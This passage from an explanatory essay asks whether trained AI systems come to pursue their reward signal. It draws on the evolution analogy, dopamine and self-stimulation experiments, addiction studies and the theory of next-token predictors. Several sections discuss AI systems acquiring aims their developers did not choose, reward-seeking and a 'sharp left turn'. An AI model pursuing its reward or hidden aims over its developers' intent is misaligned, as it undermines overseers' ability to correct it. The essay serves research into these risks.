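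The departure from fitness is also only partial. Most people want some children, and for most of history wanting children, food and status was enough to keep the species going. Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence that family sizes in traditional societies come close to what would maximize fitness locally. Behavior moved much further from maximizing fitness when conditions changed. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about the celibate monk, whose brain evolved to promote reproduction but now operates far outside the conditions it evolved in.

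### Is evolution a good analogy for training?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training will give a powerful AI aims its developers did not choose, and human evolution is one of their main examples. Our ancestors' taste for sweetness led them to energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost none. On the book's website, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* applies the argument to language models, arguing that an AI trained to be very good at prediction "is not likely to care only about prediction" and would probably acquire strange pursuits of its own.

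The human case supports the claim that a trained network could end up not aiming at its training objective. To show that this is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares need evolution and training to be alike in the relevant respects. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in a series of essays that they are not.

Pope's main objection is that the analogy compares training with the wrong process. Evolution affects people's desires only through the genome, so it could not correct an adult who wanted the wrong thing, whereas gradient descent corrects the network itself. Pope therefore thinks learning within a person's lifetime is a better comparison. In that case, people like ice cream because their brains rewarded them for eating it, as we would expect if learning works. Developers who don't want a network to acquire some taste can avoid rewarding it.

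This weakens the analogy, but a defender can reply that even direct correction can't separate two aims that earned the same reward throughout training. Developers also can't avoid rewarding something they haven't noticed. A grader that gives higher scores to confident answers will reward confident mistakes until someone notices.

The same difference matters to a forecast Soares made in 2022. Human abilities grew suddenly, from stone tools to spacecraft, but our concern for inclusive fitness did not grow with them. Soares expects AI to go through a similar "sharp left turn", in which its abilities extend to new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Pope replies that our abilities took off because evolution had produced brains and cultures that learn vastly faster than it does. AI training is already the fast process, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump. His reply is weaker if AI systems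 begin to do much of the work of improving AI, since that could again put a faster process inside a slower one.

Another difference is which concepts the learner has. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so selection could not strengthen a desire for it. A language model has usually read a great deal about rewards and graders before its first reinforcement learning step, so if working out what the grader rewards raises its score, training can strengthen that habit from the beginning. For this reason, a network may be more likely to aim at its reward than people were to aim at fitness, and the human case would then be falsely reassuring about reward-seeking.

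We can't learn from the human case what happens when the concept of genetic fitness is there from the start. People have had the concept for only two or three generations, and they learned of it after evolution had shaped their motives. Few men who hear about it donate sperm as a result, but selection has had hardly any time to act on the few who do care.

Unlike natural selection, developers can read and change every weight, test the network in new situations, and retrain it if they dislike what they see. Pope and Nora Belrose have argued that this makes AI much easier to control than the evolutionary comparison suggests. Critics answer that being able to read billions of numbers doesn't mean understanding them, and that developers will retrain a network only if they find the fault in testing. Still, when contraception separated sex from reproduction, no one could adjust human desires to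 match, whereas developers who find a similar gap in a network can at least try to close it.

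## Laboratory experiments: do animals and humans want their own reward signals?

Pope objected to the evolutionary analogy, arguing that training a network is more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution. If he is right, we should ask whether animals and people pursue the signals that train them as they learn. Neuroscientists have found a likely candidate for such a signal in the brain, and they can produce it artificially with an electrode or a drug. They can therefore run a dissociation test by offering an animal the signal without the food or company that usually produces it.

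### The brain's teaching signal

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release to influence other neurons. According to an influential account, a burst of dopamine signals that an outcome was better than expected, and the brain uses the burst to adjust its expectations and behaviour. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this idea to experiments on animal learning. In the 1960s Leon Kamin found that a rat that has learned that one cue predicts an outcome learns little or nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first. Although the second cue comes just as close to the outcome, the outcome no longer surprises the rat.

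In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this dependence on surprise into an algorithm called temporal difference learning. It gives each moment a value, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The learner updates these values using the reward prediction error:

error = reward received + γ × (value of the next moment) − (value of the present moment)

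Here γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that discounts later rewards. Suppose a lamp lights up at unpredictable times, a drop of juice worth 1 always follows, and we can ignore the discount. At first a monkey hasn't learned that juice follows the lamp, so the lamp's value is 0 and the juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1. After many repetitions the lamp has a value of 1. It now produces an error of 1 when it lights up, because the monkey suddenly expects more reward, and the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

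In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one. These neurons did not react to a reward the monkey fully expected, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on dopamine neurons in rats, and the rats then learned about a cue that Kamin's rats would have ignored. Briefly silencing the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing reward.

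A signal like this can train an animal's behaviour without being the animal's goal. When a monkey fully expects its juice, the juice produces no dopamine burst, but the monkey still drinks it. If it drank only to get the burst, it would have no reason to drink. A simpler explanation is that the monkey wants juice, and that earlier bursts taught it what to do when the lamp lights.

But dopamine probably does more than teach. In a 2013 experiment, dopamine release climbed steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected, which the standard prediction-error model doesn't predict. Some researchers think the climb reflects motivation, while others can reproduce it by changing how the model values places near the goal. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either substantially improve the prediction-error account or abandon it.

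### Rats that stimulate their own brains

Olds and Milner (1954) reported the first experiments in which rats worked for an electric pulse to the brain, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats received only the pulse for pressing a lever, yet it was about as effective as natural rewards.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the follow-up work. Even when the pedal did nothing, a rat in a small box pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was where the rat looked out of the box. After that, the rat pressed it at most five times an hour. When each press delivered an electrical pulse of up to half a second to the brain, the rate depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes at the front of the forebrain pressed about 200 times an hour. Those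 with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus, deep in the brain, often reached 5,000, and a site in the midbrain produced rates as high as 7,000.

To test whether the rats sought the pulse or had merely fallen into a compulsive movement in a cramped box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days, although they had received no stimulation yet on those days. They evidently remembered where the pulse was and headed for it.

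In another experiment, a rat could get three pulses of brain stimulation at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at a second lever. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did for food. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy gave hungry rats a choice between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept choosing stimulation even though they were starving.

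Some rats also showed no obvious sign of having had enough. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain did slow down. One pressed 1,000 times in total whether it had one hour a day or 24.

These rats pursued an artificial reward signal only after they had found it by accident. The pulse then strengthened pressing as any other reward would. The results also don't show that the rats wanted reward in general. Hunger made rats press more at some electrode sites, and male sex hormone did so at others. One castrated rat pressed readily when it had plenty of testosterone, but when it had little, it would not press even for a much stronger current. Olds inferred that the brain has separate reward systems for food, sex and other needs. If so, a rat at the pedal may have been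 pursuing something closer to food or sex than to reward in general.

### Compulsive self-stimulation in people

A few patients with electrodes implanted in their brains have used them compulsively. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, implanted for chronic pain, that also produced erotic sensations. According to the case report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she ran the device continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. The bursts did not lead to orgasm, and she had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At the worst point she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family.

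Her case is stronger evidence than the rats' in one respect, because she had people she cared about and could see what the device was doing to her life, and it still took over her behaviour. But we can't tell from a single patient in chronic pain how often this would happen to others.

She continued to use stimulation without reaching climax, which raises the question of what such patients get out of it. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports on two patients who could stimulate several regions of their own brains, and concludes that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

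### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produces the pleasure of a reward. The psychologist Kent Berridge tested it by watching rats' faces, because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions after a toxin injection. They never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and then they gaped at it.

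Raising dopamine activity made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, but patients with apathy still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

Berridge concluded that the brain produces "wanting" and "liking" separately, and that dopamine is needed only for "wanting". He uses quotation marks because this kind of wanting is a pull towards rewards and their cues that a person may not be aware of. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

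This complicates the claim that something "wants reward". The users' choices followed the drug, but they could not report any plan to get it. A test based on choices, such as Turner's, would count these users as choosing cocaine, but it couldn't show whether they also valued the drug or looked forward to it.

### What rats choose when they have alternatives

*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* points out that most experiments on addiction let an animal choose only between taking a drug and not taking it. A rat may keep pressing the lever because it has nothing else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats an alternative. One lever delivered 0.25 milligrams of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices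 between them.

The 43 rats that could choose either reward preferred the sweet water from the second day, and 94 per cent of rats ended up preferring it. But when one lever gave cocaine and the other gave nothing, rats came to prefer the cocaine lever, and in another test rats chose cocaine over plain water.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to overturn the preference:

- They raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and the rats still preferred the sweet water.
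- They delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, because cocaine takes about six seconds to act. The rats chose sweet water slightly less often but still preferred it.
- They let 11 rats take cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. These rats more than tripled their daily intake, but none of them preferred cocaine when it was later offered against sweet water.

Cocaine raises a rat's dopamine without food, drink or company. If rats took the strongest available route to a dopamine signal, they should have preferred cocaine at high doses. Their preference for saccharin is not proof of good judgement, though, because saccharin has no calories. Lenoir and colleagues suspect that rats, like people, are born oversensitive to sweetness, so the experiment may have compared two artificially strong rewards.

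The preference also depended on how much work the rewards required. In a later study, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, researchers made 11 rats work harder and harder for sweet water, up to 16 times as hard as for cocaine, to find the point at which they switched. *Sugar addiction* argues from other tests that rodents are less strongly motivated by sugar than by cocaine or heroin. The choice experiments show that a rat that takes a drug when it has nothing else to do will often choose something else when it can, but they don't give a fixed ranking of rewards.

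Time with another rat can be that alternative. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats trained to take methamphetamine or heroin usually chose company over the drug. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes their 2021 work with cocaine, in which every rat always chose company unless the researchers made it wait a long time or punished the choice. Choosing company still involves the reward system that can keep a rat pressing a pedal. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* identified neurons that were active when rats met younger rats, and found that rats would work to have those neurons switched on.

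People vary in their susceptibility to addiction too. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Most people who try heroin therefore don't become addicted, but a rate of at least one in four is still substantial.

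### What is a lever press for?

Choice experiments tell us which outcome an animal prefers, but a rat could press a lever for food without having the food in mind. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a way to tell the difference, now called outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes how such an experiment works:

1. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food.
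2. They pair the food with a drug that causes nausea, until the rat develops an aversion to it.
3. They return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers any food, and record how much it presses.

Withholding the food in the last step is essential. If each press still produced the unpleasant food, the rat could learn from that to stop pressing. Without the food, any change in its pressing must come from what it already knew.

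Rats with a moderate amount of training press the lever less once the food disgusts them. Rewards had strengthened the press before the rats became ill, and nothing has happened at the lever since to weaken it, so rats that merely repeated whatever earned a reward should press as much as before. Instead, they combine two facts they learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that the food is now disgusting, so their pressing must have been directed at the food.

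With much more training, the result can change. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* notes that Adams discovered that overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and that many later studies confirmed this. Researchers call this behavior a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the act regardless of the outcome. Two rats trained with the same reward can therefore press the lever for different reasons, one to get food and the other out of habit, and an observer who knew only what they had been rewarded for could not tell which was which.

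Habits have proved harder to produce than early work suggested. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions did not become habits even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just been given alcohol. As training went on, some rats became less sensitive to this treatment and others became more sensitive. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which repetition failed to turn people's actions into habits.

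Habit is also not the only reason an action might continue after devaluation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that researchers may mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if they haven't devalued the outcome enough, since someone who still slightly wants the reward has a reason to keep working for it. Robinson and Berridge add that addicts may keep seeking a drug they no longer like because they still "want" it. They also doubt that habit can explain much of addiction, since people have to solve new problems every day to get money for drugs and find a dealer. So when devaluation reduces an action, we have good evidence that the action was directed at the outcome, but we learn much less when the action continues.

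A trained AI agent might act out of habit, doing what it has learned to do in a situation without wanting its reward or wanting to do its task. This possibility matters because people often argue over which of the two the agent wants.

### Would people choose a machine that feels good?

We can ask people what they would choose. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. In the passage quoted on a University of Notre Dame course page, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asked, "What else can matter to us, than how our lives feel from the inside?" Most people are reluctant to plug in, and he took this as evidence that something besides how our lives feel matters to us. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience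 Machine*, his 1974 version offered two years at a time, while a 1989 version was for life.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were refusing for a different reason, namely that they prefer to keep the life they have. de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to suppose that they were already in the machine and could unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results:

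| What the students learned about their real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered greatly to most people, we would expect far more of the first group to have unplugged. De Brigard concludes that the usual reaction to Nozick's machine reflects status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, and is not evidence that people value reality.

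The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking what would be best for someone else. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5 per cent of his 82 subjects thought a man called Boris should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than chose it under Nozick's original wording.

These surveys weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't support the view that people aim only at pleasant experiences. Half of the students in the Monaco version turned down a life of wealth and success. They may have preferred the friends and projects they already had, even if these were simulated, or they may have disliked change. The samples were small, and people might choose differently if offered a real machine.

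Nozick's machine also differs from Olds's pedal in that it provides experiences, such as the feeling of having written a novel, whereas the pedal delivers a pulse to part of the brain that normally responds to such things. Berridge's work suggests that someone could be drawn to the pulse without enjoying it much, so people who refuse to enter the machine might not resist the pedal.

### What carries over to a neural network

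Direct access to a reward signal can take over an animal's or a person's behaviour, but most animals and people with good alternatives do not organize their lives around it. Turner has drawn on human values to argue that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that wants reward, and critics reply that humans plan with models of the world. Networks also differ from animals in ways that make both behavioural findings hard to transfer.

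Dopamine appears to influence what an animal does at the time as well as what it learns, whereas a network may never receive its reward as an input. After training there is usually no reward at all, so a deployed chatbot has nothing like the woman's electrode to switch on. Something closer to Olds's experiment could happen during training. If a policy took an action that directly increased its own score by accident, as the rats did when they first pressed the lever, the update would make that action more likely, whether or not the policy had wanted a higher score beforehand.

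The alternatives to reward also differ for rats and neural networks. Lenoir's rats had an evolved taste for sweetness and Venniro's had an evolved interest in other rats, and cocaine had to compete with these preferences. A neural network begins with random weights and has no inherited needs. Pretraining on human text could give it tendencies that compete with reward, but we can't infer from the rats' behaviour how strong those tendencies would be or whether they would survive reinforcement learning.

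The method of outcome devaluation transfers to neural networks better than the results do. Researchers can train a model, hold its weights fixed, and tell it that the grader now rewards something different. As with the rat, no new reward can teach the model what to do, so any change in its behaviour must come from the information. If it changes its answers to suit the new grader, that is evidence that it was acting on its beliefs about what earns reward. If it doesn't, it may care about the task, be following a habit, or not have believed what it was told.

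## Theory: from an ideal next-token predictor to what a trained model must compute

Mathematics can help us work out what a language model must compute to predict text, because we can define the best possible next-token predictor exactly and derive what it would need to know. Animal experiments can't show this, though they can test whether a learner pursues the signal that trains it. It is harder to apply conclusions about the ideal predictor to the networks that companies train.

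### The loss and the predictor that minimizes it

The cross-entropy is the usual loss for text prediction, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a network gave to each next token. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token costs one bit if the network gave it a probability of one half, two bits if the probability was a quarter, and nothing if the network was certain of it. (With natural logarithms, one bit is about 0.69.)

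Suppose that in a collection of weather reports, "tomorrow we expect" leads to "rain" three times in four and to "snow" otherwise. Three predictors that differ in how much probability they give "rain" would do as follows:

| Probability given to "rain" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 99% | 1.67 bits |

The predictor that assigns "rain" a probability of 99 per cent loses almost nothing when the word is "rain", but 6.6 bits each time it is "snow". The average loss is lowest when the predictor assigns "rain" its true probability, 75 per cent.

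This holds for any number of possible tokens. Write *r* for the true probability of a token and *p* for the probability the network gives it. Summing over all the tokens that could come next,

cross-entropy = −Σ *r* log *p* = −Σ *r* log *r* − Σ *r* log (*p*/*r*)

The term −Σ *r* log *r* is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the network can't change it. The remaining term, −Σ *r* log (*p*/*r*), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because the natural logarithm of any positive number *z* is at most *z* − 1, so Σ *r* log (*p*/*r*) is at most Σ (*p* − *r*) = 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when *p* equals *r* for every token. The ideal predictor, which gives every possible next token its true probability, therefore has the lowest cross-entropy. In the weather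 example its loss is still 0.81 bits, because the reports aren't fully predictable.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, apply the same identity to whole texts. They add that minimizing the loss moves a model towards the source of its training text only "up to model capacity".

"True probability" here means how often a token follows the preceding text, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. If a third of the pages that answer an arithmetic problem get it wrong, the ideal predictor gives the wrong answers a third of the probability. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues therefore asked whether a model that becomes more certain of an answer as it reasons is also getting closer to the right one. They tested sixteen models on four sets of reasoning problems. In base models, growing certainty did not reliably mean that the right answer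 was becoming more probable. The link was generally stronger in models with post-training.

A system that produces one token at a time can represent texts with an overall plan, though some people suspect it can't. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. Every distribution of texts therefore has some next-token predictor that reproduces it, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. An ideal predictor of published proofs would write proofs as often as the people who published them, and its proofs would be as good.

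### The argument from perfect prediction

In a 2023 interview, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that people's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor of their words would have to work out what those are. He thought such a predictor could then extrapolate "to a pretty decent degree" to what an imaginary person of far greater ability would say.

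*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question. The professor thinks in silence and then answers. To predict the answer, a system must predict how the professor will understand the question and apply what they know. If it can predict an answer that has never appeared before, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

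Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "8051, 83, 97". Whoever wrote the line only had to multiply, but a predictor that has read "8051" has to find its factors. People make errors without trying, but predicting which error a person will make requires knowing that person very well. A model also has to predict, token by token, scientific results that nobody could have foreseen and passages that writers may have spent days on. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

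A predictor that perfectly understood every author's mind would still lose bits on the prime factors, and one that was better at mathematics would lose fewer. The training objective therefore doesn't limit a system to surface imitation or to the abilities of the people who wrote its training text. One commenter on the post observed, though, that practically every task lacks such a limit, including playing chess and calculating the digits of pi. We can't tell how much skill a particular system has acquired from the fact that its task rewards unlimited skill.

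Another commenter pointed out that the post's title is a claim about what GPTs are, while its examples support only a claim about what developers train them to do. Showing that the trained networks think in an unfamiliar way would require a further argument.

A third objection was that comparing the difficulty of predicting text with that of being human makes little sense unless we say how well each task must be done. No one can predict the internet perfectly, but no one can perfectly predict what their own eyes will see next either. Yudkowsky confirmed a more modest reading, that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

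The prime factors example also shows that the loss can reward an ability that no network trained on it will acquire. Nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two very large primes, and Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage it. The professor example shows that if a system could predict new physics, it would have to be able to do physics, but we have to test a given model to find out whether it can make such predictions.

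*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* extends the argument from understanding to aims. It suggests that pure prediction training would eventually produce a system that steers, partly because the best way to predict something is often to make it happen. This reason is less convincing for pretraining, where the text is already written and a network can't lower its loss by changing the world. Gradient descent therefore doesn't reward attempts to do so. The page also argues that a good predictor may need to direct its own attention to the relevant parts of a problem. That is plausible, but a system could do this without having any aims for the outside world.

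### One example: learning to add

A simple example shows how a trained network can differ from an ideal predictor. Suppose the network's training text contains lines such as "47 + 85 = 132", where both numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 99, giving 10,000 equally likely pairs. Assume for simplicity that the answer is a single token.

A predictor that ignores the two numbers can still learn how common each answer is. The answer 99 comes from 100 different pairs, so it appears once in 100 lines. The answers 0 and 198 come from one pair each, so each appears once in 10,000 lines. If the predictor gives every answer its correct frequency, its loss averages about 7.4 bits per line, roughly the same as guessing among 165 equally likely answers. A predictor that adds correctly has zero loss, but so does one that can't add and has memorized a table of all 10,000 pairs.

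An incomplete table is easier to tell from addition. If the training text contains 10,000 such lines with the pairs drawn at random, about 37 per cent of the possible pairs will never appear in it:

| Predictor | Loss on pairs in the training text | Loss on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the numbers | 7.4 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Looks them up in a table, and otherwise guesses from frequencies | 0 | about 7.4 bits |
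| Adds | 0 | 0 |

On new lines, the table would have an average loss of about 2.7 bits, while the predictor that adds would still have zero loss. But training adjusts the network only on the lines in its training set, where the two predictors have the same loss, so the loss does not favor addition.

A predictor that had memorized its training text would have a lower loss on that text than the ideal predictor, which must allow for all the ways each sentence could have continued. The ideal predictor does best on new text from the same source. So people who say that training pushes a network towards understanding are assuming that something prevents it from just memorizing.

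A network can't memorize every sum of two 20-digit numbers, because the table would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, more than any network or training text could hold. The method of adding and carrying stays the same however long the numbers are. It may also be easier to learn. An improvement in adding helps with many pairs of numbers at once, whereas a table entry helps with only one, so updates from different lines of training text can reinforce one another.

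But learning a task lowers the average loss less when the task is rare. If only one line in a million is a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by about 7.4 millionths of a bit per line. If placing commas better saved a thousandth of a bit on every line, it would lower the loss about 135 times as much. A network with too few weights to learn both would reach a lower loss by learning to place commas. A 2023 paper by McCoy and colleagues, which Bachmann and Nagarajan cite, argues that a model's performance on such tasks must depend greatly on how often the task appeared in pretraining.

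A larger network has room for both, though, and a larger body of text contains more sums. Real text also uses arithmetic in receipts, sports results and dates, so learning it improves prediction more than a count of lines like these would suggest. We should therefore expect what a network learns to depend on its size and data as well as its objective.

Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is consistent with his 2023 remarks, which described what predicting well enough would require. A model can predict most text well and still do badly on cases unlike any it has seen.

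### What a good predictor has to keep track of

An ideal predictor is defined only by its outputs, so an impossibly large table that listed the right probabilities after every possible text would qualify. A predictor that reads one token at a time and relies on its memory of earlier tokens is more constrained. According to a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield, if its next-token predictions are as good as possible, its memory must hold everything from the past that helps predict the entire future.

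Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why with a simple source of text. The source writes a 0, then a 1, then either digit at random, and repeats these three steps forever. Imagine that you start reading in the middle and see two digits:

- If you see "01", you know that the random digit comes next, because no other part of the cycle can produce "01". After that will come a 0.
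- If you see "10", the 0 may have been the random digit, in which case the next digit is 0. Or the 1 may have been the random digit, in which case the next is 1. The two are equally likely.

After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the text was "01", and has only a one in four chance of being 0 if it was "10". A reader who treated the two cases alike because they give the same next-token probabilities would do worse one step later. The reader needs to remember a belief state, which is the probability that the source is at each step of its cycle, given the text so far.

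It is less clear whether this applies to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, because a transformer has access to all the earlier text each time it predicts. To test this, Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token in text generated by small artificial sources whose workings they knew. They recorded the numbers the networks computed at each layer, then used linear regression to look for the belief states in those numbers.

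One source had three hidden states and three tokens, and theory predicted that its belief states would form a fractal inside a triangle. The pattern emerged gradually in the network's last layer during training. It collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text, so it was not just an artifact of the regression.

Another source generated two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether they matched. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities, so it better tests whether a network represents more than those probabilities. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The network had evidently kept information that it didn't need to predict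 the next token.

This is good evidence that next-token training can produce more than shallow associations between neighbouring tokens, at least in small networks. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. They note that for natural language, a network couldn't hold the full set of belief states and would have to compress them, and nobody had worked out what would be lost. They also didn't test whether the networks use the belief states to make their predictions. The theory didn't require the linear layout they found, and someone has since built by hand a transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

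The mathematics also qualifies Sutskever's phrase "underlying reality". Infinitely many hidden machines can produce exactly the same distribution of text, and prediction training does not favor any one of them. A network can therefore learn from this training at most the distinctions that affect the text.

### What a capable agent has to know

Someone can make good predictions without knowing what causes what. Suppose a town's records show only whether it rained each day and whether people carried umbrellas. Someone could predict either fact from the other without knowing that rain causes people to carry umbrellas. The direction matters when something other than rain changes how many people carry them. If a shop gives away umbrellas on a dry day, a person who knows only that rain and umbrellas go together will expect rain.

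Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a general version of this for an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables can be changed by intervention. If the agent's decisions are nearly optimal under a large enough set of interventions, an observer can use those decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The reconstruction becomes exact as the decisions become optimal.

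The theorem holds for almost all environments of the kind it covers, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent's decision must not alter the environment, the best decision must depend on what the environment is like, and the reconstruction needs the agent's policy for each change to the environment. Good performance on one fixed distribution of data generally isn't enough, so a language model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions just by predicting its training text well. That text may describe many interventions and their results, but we would have to test whether the model can handle new ones.

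Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment. By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Their agent can see the whole environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and in which every state can be reached from every other. For goals made up of as many as *n* steps, it succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. They show that an observer could then work out any transition probability *P* from the agent's policy, with an error no larger than

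√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a door. We tell the agent to pull the lever 100 times, but first to choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Then we repeat this with 40, 50 and so on. An agent that is good at achieving such goals must change its choice near the true number. We can estimate the probability from where it switches, even if the agent never states one.

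If the door opens half the time and the agent is optimal for goals of 51 steps, the formula gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one could be off by 0.14 at 51 steps, but by at most 0.014 at 5,001 steps. An agent that is competent over long tasks must therefore have accurate knowledge, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, an optimal agent at 51 steps could be off by about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

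Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. They construct such an agent that is optimal whatever value a transition probability takes, so an observer could learn nothing about that value from its choices. This result doesn't directly apply to a next-token predictor, even though the predictor also looks only one step ahead, because a predictor has to give the probabilities themselves, while this agent only has to pick an action.

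As a test, the researchers trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose at random. This weakens the guarantee in one way, because longer goals no longer make up for a fixed rate of failure. Nayebi also shows that agents that see only part of their environment need a memory that works like a belief state. But theorems of this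 kind can show only that an agent must make the distinctions its goals test.

These theorems support the claim that very general competence requires knowledge of the world, whatever objective produced it. They show that the agent's policy contains this information, but Richens and colleagues note that the theorems don't prove the agent uses a world model to plan. A giant list of the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, since an observer could extract the same probabilities from it.

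### Where next-token training misses a solution it could represent

A network can fall short of the ideal predictor for reasons other than size and rarity. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task on which networks failed even though the networks were big enough and their training text contained only examples of the task.

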